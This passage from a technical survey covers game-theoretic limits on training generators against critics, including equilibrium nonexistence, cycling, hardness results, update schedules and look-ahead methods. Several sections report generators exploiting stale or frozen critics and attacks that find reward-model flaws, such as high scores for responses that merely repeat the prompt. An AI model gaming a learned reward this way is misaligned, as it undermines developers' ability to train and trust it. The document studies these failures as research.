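Any game with finitely many players and strategies has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. But training two networks picks one set of weights for each from a continuous range, and there may be no equilibrium among these choices. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove this in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* for a case where the generator can't reproduce the data. The data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1, but the generator can only shift standard normal noise, not stretch it. The theorem covers the original GAN loss with an unrestricted discriminator and two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, one of them only for one-dimensional data.

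In the one-dimensional Wasserstein case, the discriminator gives each number a score for realness, with a slope of at most 1. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium must use the generator with the best guaranteed result, which here outputs the noise unchanged. Real data lie further from zero than this noise, so the discriminator's best response is the score $|x|$. But against that fixed score, the generator would gain by shifting all its output far to one side, so there is no equilibrium. If instead the data are narrower than the noise and the generator can't compress the noise, the best Wasserstein generator is part of an equilibrium.

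Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three kinds of GAN on both handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. In all six cases the generator's loss fell quickly, so the end point had not been a local Nash equilibrium, and the images lost their quality. The generator had been producing good images only because the discriminator kept responding to it. They propose an alternative to Nash equilibrium called a proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may adjust a little after each change by the generator. They prove that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN provides one.

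In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) constructs a worse case. He considers "markets", in which players interact in zero-sum pairs and may each have a further loss of their own, as in the three-learner toy. His example has two players, whose losses both go to infinity as the parameters do. A single loss function with this property would be guaranteed a minimum. In this market, the gradients vanish only at one point, a strict maximum, where each player could reduce its own loss by moving in any direction. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where the gradients vanish and avoids strict maxima. Any reasonable algorithm must therefore either cycle or diverge to infinite losses here.

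An algorithm can fail even when a good solution exists. For any reasonable algorithm and any bounded, continuous distribution of starting points, Letcher constructs a market where the gradients vanish only at a strict minimum, but the algorithm fails with probability as close to 1 as desired. The algorithm reaches the minimum only if it starts in a tiny region around it.

### Cycles that better update rules don't escape

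The circling in the game $xy$ has known remedies. Extragradient methods take a trial step and then update with the gradient found there, and optimistic methods approximate this using the previous gradient. Both converge on $xy$ without noise. Letcher's third theorem gives a zero-sum game on which they fail, along with alternating updates and symplectic gradient adjustment. One player minimises, and the other maximises,

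$$xy-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac14y^4.$$

In continuous time, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $x^2+y^2-x^4-y^4$. This is positive at distances below 1 and negative beyond $\sqrt2$, so the players end up in the ring between these distances. The gradients vanish only at the origin, so the players never come to rest in the ring. Letcher proves that, for small enough steps and almost every starting point, all the methods he considers stay bounded without converging.

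It follows that no quantity can measure progress in this game as the loss does in ordinary training. If a continuous measure fell at every step until the algorithm stopped, the algorithm would have to converge, so no such measure exists for reasonable algorithms that stay bounded in this game.

In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) find similar behaviour in a game very close to $xy$. They add a small term to the payoff, giving $xy+\varepsilon(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4)$. Half the squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate $\varepsilon(y^2-y^4)$. Over one lap of radius $r$, $y^2$ averages $r^2/2$ and $y^4$ averages $3r^4/8$, so the two balance at $r^2=4/3$. Smaller circles grow and larger ones shrink, so play settles near a radius of 1.15, where the gradients don't vanish.

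Extragradient counteracts rotation with an inward correction, but the correction vanishes as the step size goes to zero, while the added term remains. Hsieh and colleagues prove that simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic methods can all end up on such cycles with high probability, even with noisy gradients. Their theorems assume shrinking steps, though simulations with constant steps gave similar results. In another example, a stable solution exists at about $(0.08, 0.4)$, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels most trajectories before they reach it. Averaging over the run doesn't fix this, because the average can converge to a point where the gradients aren't zero.

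### Two teams

The critic and the judge form a team if a developer rewards them equally for catching the generator's mistakes. Kalogiannis and colleagues study games between two teams in which teammates share a payoff but choose their strategies independently. Their game model doesn't cover a judge with its own objective, but it shows how shared interests can destabilise training.

Their main example is matching pennies with two players per team. If both teammates show the same side, their team plays that side. When both teams have matching teammates, they play ordinary matching pennies for a stake of 1. When only one team does, it wins $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1. The only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

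To see why it is unstable, let $p_1,p_2$ be the first team's leanings towards heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads, and $q_1,q_2$ the second team's. The first team's expected payoff is

$$\tfrac14(p_1+p_2)(q_1+q_2)+\tfrac{\omega}{2}(p_1p_2-q_1q_2).$$

The first term makes the teams rotate, as in the game $xy$. The second rewards teammates for leaning the same way, so if one leans slightly towards heads, the other gains by doing the same. Under gradient updates, the combined leanings $s=p_1+p_2$ and $t=q_1+q_2$ change in proportion to

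$$\dot s=\omega s+t,\qquad \dot t=\omega t-s,$$

which is an outward spiral even in continuous time. The toy system diverges for a similar reason when the critic and the judge share a payoff.

Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that gradient updates, extragradient, optimistic gradient updates and optimistic multiplicative weights all fail to converge here from almost every starting point, for step sizes below stated limits. In a variant with different payoffs, the averages also converge, but not to a Nash equilibrium. A fifth method converges locally under a condition on the eigenvalues at the equilibrium, which the matching-pennies game satisfies. In this method, each player keeps a slowly moving estimate of where play will settle, and a feedback term holds its strategy near that estimate.

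### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Even where an equilibrium exists, finding it can take impractically long. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies smooth two-player zero-sum games with linear constraints that link the players, so one player's permitted moves depend on the other's choice. The goal is to find a point where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, such a point always exists for $\delta<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, but finding it is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

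Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound, without any unproven assumption about complexity, for algorithms that can only query the payoff's value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially in at least one of the dimension, $1/\varepsilon$, $L$ and the maximum slope. For a single bounded loss, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum using a number of queries proportional to $L/\varepsilon$.

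If players may make large moves, a game may have no solution. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and one tries to minimise $(x-y)^2$ while the other tries to maximise it. One wants the numbers to match and the other wants them far apart, so at least one player can always gain by moving. Deciding whether a game of this kind has even an approximate solution is NP-hard.

The hardness result for linked constraints might not have applied to adversarial training, since a generator's weights don't normally limit what weights a critic may have. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) removes this restriction and proves that finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if every parameter of both players ranges freely between 0 and 1. Earlier proofs used the constraints to keep the two players' choices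 close together. Without them, when one player imitates its opponent, the opponent moves away because their goals are opposed. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a payoff that encodes a circuit of logical gates, so that any equilibrium solves either the circuit or another hard problem embedded in the payoff.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows PPAD-hardness for even simpler payoffs, bilinear ones such as $xy$, under linked constraints that differ between the players. Adding a judge can't make the general problem easier, because that problem includes cases where the judge's verdicts affect nobody, and those cases are equivalent to the two-player problem.

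### One rule for every game

Hardness limits how fast a method can work, but in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) ask whether any rule would reach equilibrium in every game given unlimited time. They consider rules that are continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so the current strategies alone determine what happens next. For one game with two players and three strategies each, they prove that no such rule converges uniformly to the whole set of Nash equilibria.

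The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies is a solid without holes. If every starting point flowed to the loop in a uniform way, the solid would shrink continuously onto the loop, which is topologically impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out weaker kinds of convergence. A rule that moves straight towards one chosen point on the loop reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, but play that starts near another part of the loop can move away from the loop before it reaches that point.

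A continuous loop of equilibria requires exact coincidences in the payoffs, so almost all games lack one. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues prove that a version of this rule converges uniformly, although moving straight towards an equilibrium requires computing it first. They also prove a version of their impossibility theorem for approximate equilibria that doesn't depend on exact coincidences. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it holds for errors up to about 0.09, and for smaller errors it extends to a range of nearby games. The theorem doesn't cover randomised rules, some of which converge to approximate equilibria.

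Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the main obstacle is the difficulty of computing each step. They conjecture that if some rule with efficiently computable steps converged to a Nash equilibrium in every game, however slowly, then every problem in PPAD would be easy to solve. The conjecture remains open, but they prove a partial result. No such rule can come with an efficiently computable measure of progress unless every problem in PPAD also belongs to CLS, a class within PPAD that includes finding the points where gradient descent stops.

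### From worst cases to trained networks

None of these theorems shows that a trained language model will cycle. Letcher leaves open whether these cycles occur in large networks, and so do Hsieh and colleagues. The payoffs in the hardness proofs encode logical circuits, and there is no evidence that a judge's verdicts on biographies or programs do anything similar. Difficult games can also produce good models. Kalogiannis and colleagues found that GANs with several generators did better for their size than GANs with one generator, and each generator learned one cluster of a synthetic dataset.

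Under mild conditions, gradient descent on one loss function provably reaches a point where the gradient almost vanishes, but it has no such general guarantee with two opposed losses. This weakens the common reply that ordinary neural network training is also hard in the worst case, yet works well. The reply is fair when the goal is to find the best possible weights, but less convincing when the goal is a local solution.

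Not all the counterexamples depend on finely tuned payoffs. Hsieh and colleagues note that attracting cycles like theirs survive small changes to a game, whereas the perfect circles of $xy$ do not. This doesn't show how common such cycles are in practice, but it means a developer can't infer convergence from the update rule alone. Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test could provide some direct evidence on a language-model pipeline. The developer would freeze the critic and the judge, keep training the generator, and compare its reward with an outside check.

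## Updating the models in turns or at different speeds

The simplest changes to joint training alter only the update schedule and keep each model's gradient the same. A developer can update the models in turns, so that each one responds to the other's newest version, or let the critic learn faster than the generator.

### Taking turns

In the game $xy$, suppose the second player waits for the first player's new value before moving:

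$$x_{k+1}=x_k-h\,y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+h\,x_{k+1}.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{k+1}\\y_{k+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-h\\h&1-h^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_k\\y_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of this matrix is $(1-h^2)+h^2=1$ and its trace is $2-h^2$, so the eigenvalues multiply to 1 and add up to $2-h^2$. For step sizes between 0 and 2, they are a pair of complex numbers with an absolute value of 1, so the players neither spiral outward, as they do with simultaneous steps, nor approach the equilibrium.

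When the players update in turns with a step size $h$ below 2, they stay on the ellipse where $x^2-hxy+y^2$ keeps its starting value. From $(1,0)$ with $h=0.1$, their distance from equilibrium remains between 0.97 and 1.03. With $h=1$, they pass through $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and return to $(1,0)$ after six rounds. Six rounds of simultaneous updates would leave them eight times as far from equilibrium as they started. At step sizes of 2 or more, alternating updates also diverge.

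Because the orbit is now bounded, the average iterate converges, although the last iterate keeps circling. The average of $y$ over $T$ rounds is still $(x_0-x_T)/(hT)$, which tends to zero when $x_T$ stays bounded.

Giving the second player several steps per round doesn't make this game converge. That player's gradient is $x$, which stays the same while the first player waits, so $m$ steps amount to one step that is $m$ times as long. The determinant is still 1, and the ellipse only becomes flatter. Faster learning doesn't help because the payoff is linear in $y$, so the second player has no best response unless $x$ is zero.

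### A faster critic

Speed matters when the critic does have a best response. Let the generator choose $x$ to lower, and the critic choose $y$ to raise,

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2.$$

For any fixed $x$, the critic does best at $y=2x$, where the payoff is $x^2$. A critic that learns much faster than the generator stays close to $y=2x$, so the generator in effect descends $x^2$, a fixed function with its minimum at zero. The generator doesn't have to anticipate the critic's response, because its ordinary gradient, with $y$ held fixed, is $-2x+2y$, which at $y=2x$ equals $2x$, the slope of $x^2$.

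The table shows what happens in continuous time at different speeds, with the critic's speed set to 1.

| Generator's speed | Behaviour near equilibrium | Time to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spirals outward | never |
| 0.5 | circles | never |
| 0.25 | spirals inward | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | spirals inward | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | approaches without rotating | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | approaches without rotating | 33 |

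When the generator and critic update at the same speed, the critic lags so far behind that the generator diverges. Slowing the generator to a tenth of the critic's speed prevents this, but slowing it much further only makes training take longer.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*. Their theorem assumes that the gradients change at a bounded rate, that the noise in them averages out and has bounded variance, and that the weights stay bounded. Each model's step size must shrink slowly enough that the sum of its steps is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The generator's step size must also become negligible relative to the critic's. The most demanding assumption is that, for each fixed generator, the critic's training settles at a stable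 point that doesn't jump as the generator changes. The generator must then have a stable point when it faces such a critic.

Despite the title, these assumptions don't guarantee a Nash equilibrium. The example above satisfies them, but its origin is only a leader-follower equilibrium, with the generator leading. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) shows more generally that, as the critic's relative speed grows without limit, the points that attract training are the local leader-follower equilibria, except in degenerate cases where the payoff has no curvature in some direction of the critic's weights.

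The game $xy$ and the Dirac-GAN are among the degenerate cases. Whenever the Dirac-GAN's generator does not match the data, the critic can always gain by making its slope steeper, so it never reaches a best response. Making the critic 100 times as fast would only make the two models circle ten times as fast near equilibrium. A faster critic therefore removes rotation only if something else, such as well-spread data or a penalty on the critic's weights, gives it a best response it can reach.

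### Freezing the critic

Language-model experiments show more clearly what happens in the opposite case, where the critic is too slow. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained a model with 105 million parameters on puzzles such as making 24 from four given numbers. The generator represents its whole answer as a set of continuous values, refines them over 64 steps, and then converts them to text for a program to check. The critic takes a partly refined answer and predicts the probability that the finished answer will pass. Training then adjusts the generator's weights to raise that predicted probability.

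The critic's loss rewards only accurate predictions, so the two models' objectives aren't directly opposed. But the generator benefits whenever the critic overrates an answer, so training shifts it towards those answers.

Han and colleagues trained a generator on the 24 puzzle, once with a frozen critic and once with a critic that they refitted after every generator update. With the frozen critic, accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 44% to 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%. Between updates 250 and 1,500, the frozen critic's average prediction on the training batch rose from about 3 logits, or 95% confidence, to more than 80, which is practically certainty, while the share of correct answers in that batch fell from 78% to 0%. With refitting, the critic's predictions stayed in a realistic range, and accuracy peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. Training the frozen critic on more data in advance made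 it better but didn't prevent the collapse.

This is much worse than the result of freezing the critic in *RLAC*, where the generator only became more cautious, probably because its reward still came from a check against Wikipedia. In the puzzle experiment, the checking program influences the generator only through the critic, so freezing the critic also stops the generator from getting new information about which answers are correct. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing that information from the effect of the critic falling behind.

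The refitting schedule resembles the two-speed theory. For each generator update, the critic takes two steps, at a learning rate at least 100 times as high as the generator's. Every ten updates, a test measures how often the critic ranks a successful answer above a failed one, and if the rate is below 90%, the critic takes eight extra steps. But the critic is never a best response to the current generator, because it learns from a store of results that spans the last 512 updates, about a third of the run. This seems to work well enough because the generator takes small steps.

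Han and colleagues also tested how far the generator can move before the critic needs refitting. They took one large step from the starting model along the initial critic's gradient. On the 24 puzzle, a step half the distance covered by full training raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but a full-length step gave no gain. On a similar arithmetic task, the full-length step still raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so the safe distance depends on the task.

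Refitting also didn't help critics that represented the answers poorly. The critic consists of a copy of the generator's network and a small output layer. Only the output layer learns during joint training, so refitting it can't supply information that the copy doesn't extract. Accuracy ended at 13.4% when the researchers skipped the copy's preliminary training, and at 4.1% when they started the copy from random weights. On Sudoku, accuracy declined after an early peak even though the critic still ranked answers well, which suggests that a critic can rank answers well without moving the generator in a good direction.

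### How often to refresh it

If the critic has to keep learning, the developer must decide how often to update it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the critic writes advice on a draft, and the generator, which the paper calls the "actor", uses the advice to revise the draft. The two models train in turn over three long rounds. In each round, the critic first trains on 2,000 prompts while the generator stays fixed. The generator then trains on 2,000 pairs in which a judge preferred the revision to the draft.

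The control run used the same amount of data as the three-round run but in one pass, training the critic on 6,000 prompts and then the generator on 6,000 pairs. On a writing benchmark, the generator's score rose from 72.33 to 75.96 with one pass and to 76.72 with three rounds. On 50 prompts, human raters favoured the three-round model on 36 and the one-pass model on 5. The gain from using three rounds is small but probably real, though the paper's error bars cover repeated sampling from one trained model, not repeated training runs.

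Fresher criticism may explain only part of the difference between the runs. In the one-pass run, all the generator's training pairs came from the original model, while in the three-round run the later pairs came from improved versions of it. The generator would have benefited from training on its own current drafts even if the critic had stayed the same.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers isolated the mismatch between critic and generator by training critics for three different generators, then using each critic to train the same target model.

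| Critic trained for | Target model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| a 3-billion-parameter model from another family | 74.62 | 2.29 |
| a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family | 75.08 | 2.75 |
| the 8-billion-parameter target itself | 75.96 | 3.63 |

Even the worst-matched critic produced almost two thirds of the full gain. A poorly matched critic does limited harm here because its feedback isn't used as the reward. A separate judge compares each revision with the draft, so most bad feedback never reaches the generator's training data.

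*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates the critic at every training step. The critic writes grading criteria for medical questions, and a frozen judge scores each of the generator's answers against each set of criteria. The critic's reward has four equal parts: how widely its criteria spread the answers' scores, how varied the criteria are, how closely they match a reference set, and how much they help the generator revise its answers. The first part keeps the criteria up to date, because a criterion that every answer meets no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

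The updates in this method are simultaneous in the sense used for the game $xy$, although the paper describes them as alternating within each step. The algorithm computes both models' rewards from the same table of scores before it updates either model. The critic's learning rate is a quarter of the generator's, whereas the two-speed theory assumes a faster critic. Learning rates are only a rough guide to speed when the models have different rewards, but the method's success can't be attributed to a fast critic.

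With a generator of four billion parameters, the method scored 36.6% of the available points on a set of hard medical questions, compared with 27.8% for training on the fixed reference criteria and 22.5% for the original model. A run with a frozen critic fell in between. Refreshing the critic seems to help, but some of the benefit comes from using criteria written by a copy of the same model. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The same judge model also supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly.

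In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use the slowest schedule and rebuild the critic, a reward model, from scratch in each round. An attacking generator learns to write responses that this reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. They add about 1,000 of these responses to the original training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and train a new reward model. They then train a new attack against it.

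The attacks exposed weaknesses in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and another to text without punctuation. After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working and the researchers ended the process. This stopping rule is much more informative than a flat reward curve because it directly measures how much an opponent can gain against the frozen reward model, which is one half of the duality gap. However, the result depends on how strong the attacker is, and a different attack might still succeed.

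The researchers then froze the hardened reward model and trained a new generator against it. That generator stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model, but the method took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Finding a critic's errors in advance thus delays the kind of collapse seen with the frozen puzzle critic.

### When the critic wins too easily

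A critic can also fail by telling real text from generated text too well. *TraceForge* trains a critic to distinguish a model family's genuine reasoning from generated imitations. In the first attempt, the critic was smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic found shortcuts that worked well even on unseen pairs, but its verdicts gave the generator nothing to learn from.

The paper doesn't name the shortcuts. For example, the critic could have learned to reject any text with an ending typical of imitations, in which case a better imitation would score no higher than a worse one with the same kind of ending. The generator's signal also fades as the critic becomes more certain. If the critic gives a text the probability $p$ of being genuine, the slope of $p$ with respect to the critic's underlying score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.001 when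 $p$ is 0.001.

Han and colleagues measured a related effect. They normally train their generator to increase the critic's log-odds, which don't flatten out as the critic becomes certain. When they trained it to increase the critic's probability instead, its final accuracy on the 24 puzzle was 6.1 points lower.

*TraceForge* replaced the critic with one at least as large as the generator, and stopped the critic's preliminary training once it rated genuine reasoning 0.2 higher than the imitation, well short of certainty. It then ran five rounds of joint training, each with 5,000 new imitations. The critic trained on the imitations that fooled it, and the generator trained on the rest. An outside model's average rating of the imitations rose from 0.54 before joint training to 0.68.

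There is little evidence for this diagnosis. The paper gives no figures for the failed run and doesn't test the two changes separately, and its sole author is promoting a service based on the method. The problem is still plausible, though, and it qualifies the advice to let the critic learn faster. The theory requires a critic whose best response shifts gradually as the generator improves, but a critic that relies on a shortcut gives the same verdict until the shortcut stops working.

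### What the schedule can't change

A point where every model's gradient is zero remains one at any update speed, so the schedule can affect whether training reaches such a point but not where those points are. For example, in the three-learner toy system with a judge pulled towards a wrong value, continuous training ends at the same wrong point for every combination of positive speeds.

One variant in Ding and colleagues' experiments may be a real example. It kept the same schedule but removed the reference criteria, so the critic's reward depended only on its own criteria and the judge's scores. The generator still scored 34.0% on the hard medical questions, but on a second medical benchmark it fell to 41.7%, compared with 56.0% for the original model and 60.5% for the full method. It also fell below the original model on two general benchmarks. Keeping the critic up to date did not ensure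 that its criteria favored good answers in general.

Repeated retraining has the same limit. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can miss errors that both models make. More rounds of the same search wouldn't necessarily find them.

These experiments also don't show that a schedule stops rotation in language models. The puzzle critic is rewarded for accurate predictions and the writing critic for useful advice, so neither is directly rewarded for making the generator fail. Their success shows that refreshing can repair a stale critic. *TraceForge* and the attacks on reward models involve opposed goals, but neither paper reports a cross-play table, which could show whether later versions still beat the earlier ones. As in the game $xy$, taking turns can keep two opposed models that learn equally fast from diverging but still leave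 them circling the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

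## Look-ahead updates: extragradient and optimistic methods

In the game $xy$, each player's gradient depends on the opponent's current position, although the opponent is about to move. When the players take turns, one of them responds to the other's new position, so they circle instead of spiraling outward. Look-ahead methods give both players an estimate of the opponent's new position, which makes them spiral inward.

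### Three updates

With $z=(x,y)$ for both players' numbers and $\xi$ for their joint gradient, as before, plain simultaneous training follows $z_{k+1}=z_k-h\,\xi(z_k)$. The ideal look-ahead method is the proximal point step, which uses the gradient at the point where the players will land:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-h\,\xi(z_{k+1}).$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives $z_k=z_{k+1}+h\,\xi(z_{k+1})$, which is a simultaneous step from $z_{k+1}$ in the reverse direction. On $xy$, the proximal point step therefore divides the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, the same factor by which a simultaneous step multiplies it. The proximal point method converges at any step size, and faster with larger steps.

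The difficulty is that $z_{k+1}$ appears on both sides. For $xy$ this means solving two linear equations, but for neural networks every step would need its own inner training run. Extragradient replaces the unknown landing point with a guess, which it finds by taking an ordinary trial step:

$$\tilde z_k=z_k-h\,\xi(z_k),\qquad z_{k+1}=z_k-h\,\xi(\tilde z_k).$$

The players return to $z_k$ after the trial and use only the gradient they found. From $(1,0)$ with $h=0.1$, for example, the trial step leads to $(1,0.1)$, and the gradient there takes the players to $(0.99,0.1)$, slightly inside the circle. In general, one step on $xy$ gives

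$$x_{k+1}=(1-h^2)x_k-h\,y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=(1-h^2)y_k+h\,x_k,$$

so the distance is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-h^2)^2+h^2}=\sqrt{1-h^2+h^4}$.

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent skips the trial step and predicts the next gradient from the last two:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-2h\,\xi(z_k)+h\,\xi(z_{k-1}).$$

The combination $2\xi(z_k)-\xi(z_{k-1})$ is the current gradient plus its latest change, so the method assumes the gradient will change by the same amount again. The table compares the methods on $xy$ with $h=0.1$, starting at distance 1.

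| Update | Gradients per step | Distance after 100 steps | Step sizes that converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.64 | none |
| Proximal point | solves an equation | 0.61 | all |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 | below 1 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.61 | below 0.58 |

Extragradient needs twice as many gradients per step, so after 100 gradients it has only reached 0.78. This matters for language models, because computing a gradient at the trial point requires generating new answers with the trial weights and judging them. Both methods must store one extra array the size of the model, which takes 16 gigabytes for eight billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers. Extragradient keeps the starting weights while it computes the second gradient, and the optimistic update keeps the previous gradient.

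Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976 and Popov published an optimistic version in 1980, as Cai and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper on average and last iterates. Researchers have since adapted both methods to preference training of language models.

### Convergence with exact gradients

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues applied the optimistic update to GANs in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017). Their simplest example is a Wasserstein GAN in which the generator shifts normally distributed noise by $\theta$ and the discriminator scores each sample by multiplying its value by $w$. If the data have mean $v$, the payoff is $w(v-\theta)$, which is $xy$ with its equilibrium moved to $\theta=v$, $w=0$. The optimistic update converged to this equilibrium, while ordinary gradient training cycled around it. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator steps narrowed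 the cycle but did not remove it.

They prove that in any unconstrained bilinear game $x^{\mathsf T}Ay$, with any matrix $A$ and a small enough fixed step size $h$, the last iterate ends up within a distance proportional to $\sqrt h$ of the set of equilibria. This is weaker than convergence, but *Interaction Matters* (2018) shows that the last iterate converges exponentially fast when $A$ is square and has full rank.

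Daskalakis and colleagues also tested how often to train the discriminator. The optimistic update relies on predicting the opponent's effect on the gradient, and they argue that this is harder when the opponent takes several steps in between. When they trained 50 models per setting to generate short DNA sequences, one discriminator step per generator step gave better results than five. On small colour photographs, an optimistic version of Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step size to past gradients, also did best at one to one and beat ordinary Adam at either ratio. Training both networks equally often is the opposite of the advice to speed up the critic, so a developer who adopts optimistic updates may also have to change the schedule.

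Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, went beyond bilinear games. Despite the title, their method is extragradient with two gradients per step. They call a game coherent if its equilibria are exactly the points $z^*$ for which

$$\xi(z)\cdot(z-z^*)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } z.$$

Under this condition, gradient training in continuous time never takes the players further from any equilibrium. The game $xy$ meets the condition with equality, since the product is always zero. Letcher's counterexample, in which extragradient keeps moving around a ring, does not meet it, because the product is $x^4+y^4-x^2-y^2$, which is negative near the origin.

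In a coherent game on a bounded region, extragradient with exact gradients converges if the step size stays above some positive number and below $1/L$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The theorem does not give a convergence rate. Its original version also stated that every step brings the players closer to equilibrium, but Ma, Aeron and Mansour (2019), in *On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent (OMD)*, found that this steady progress begins only after enough steps.

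Nobody knows whether a generator and critic built from language models form a coherent game, but look-ahead helped on GANs that the theorem doesn't cover. Mertikopoulos and colleagues trained GANs on data with 16 clusters, and the versions without look-ahead oscillated or covered only some of the clusters over 20,000 iterations. Adding the look-ahead step greatly reduced both problems.

### How fast the last iterate converges

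Extragradient converges exponentially fast on $xy$, but a guarantee for a class of games has to hold for the slowest game in it. The usual class is convex-concave games, where each player's loss curves upwards or is flat in its own variables. For these games, after $T$ steps of extragradient or the optimistic update, the duality gap falls in proportion to $1/T$ for the average iterate, but only $1/\sqrt T$ for the last iterate. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved the last-iterate rate for both methods in 2022, and they credit Golowich and co-authors with 2020 lower bounds showing that neither method can do better in general. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 0.01 takes 100 steps for the average iterate and 10,000 for the last.

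The game $a\,xy$, where $a$ sets how strongly the players influence each other, shows where the slow rate comes from. After $T$ extragradient steps of small size $h$, players who started at distance 1 from equilibrium are about $e^{-h^2a^2T/2}$ away, and the size of the gradient is $a$ times that distance. The gradient shrinks quickly when $a$ is large and is small from the start when $a$ is very small. The worst case is $a=1/(h\sqrt T)$, where the gradient has size about $0.61/(h\sqrt T)$.

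Anchoring removes this worst case. Yoon and Ryu (2021) add a pull towards the starting point $z_0$ that weakens over time:

$$\tilde z_k=z_k+\frac{z_0-z_k}{k+2}-h\,\xi(z_k),\qquad z_{k+1}=z_k+\frac{z_0-z_k}{k+2}-h\,\xi(\tilde z_k).$$

On $a\,xy$ with small steps, the size of the gradient after $k$ steps is then at most about $2/(hk)$ for any $a$. For convex-concave games in general, the last iterate converges at the rate $1/T$, and no method that uses only gradients can do better.

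A method with a better worst-case rate can still be slower on some games. On $xy$ with steps of 0.1, the anchored method is 0.15 from the equilibrium after 100 steps, compared with 0.61 for extragradient. After 1,000 steps, extragradient is closer, at 0.007 compared with 0.010, because the anchor still pulls the players back towards a bad starting point. In a language-model pipeline, the starting point would be the untrained models.

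### Methods with too long a memory

For players who adjust probabilities over a list of strategies, the natural method is optimistic multiplicative weights, which is multiplicative weights with the latest payoffs counted twice. Its average iterate converges quickly, and its last iterate also converges in two-player zero-sum games. However, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) proves that the last iterate can take arbitrarily long to converge, even with two strategies per player.

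Their example is a game in which the row player pays the column player the amount shown, with $\delta$ a small positive number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player almost always chooses row 1, with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, and the column player chooses column 1 slightly less than half the time.

Both players start by choosing between their two options with equal probability. The column player soon moves towards column 2, and the row player responds by playing row 1 almost exclusively. Against row 1, column 1 earns only $\delta$ more per round than column 2, so the column player needs about $1/\delta$ rounds to return to column 1. During those rounds, row 1 gives the row player a lower loss than row 2, and its cumulative advantage keeps growing.

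When the column player reaches its equilibrium mixture, the row player should begin to use row 2 a little more, but its accumulated preference for row 1 takes roughly another $1/\delta$ rounds to wear off. During those rounds, the column player moves well past the equilibrium, and the duality gap rises to a constant that doesn't depend on $\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, no guarantee that depends only on the number of strategies and rounds can hold for the last iterate.

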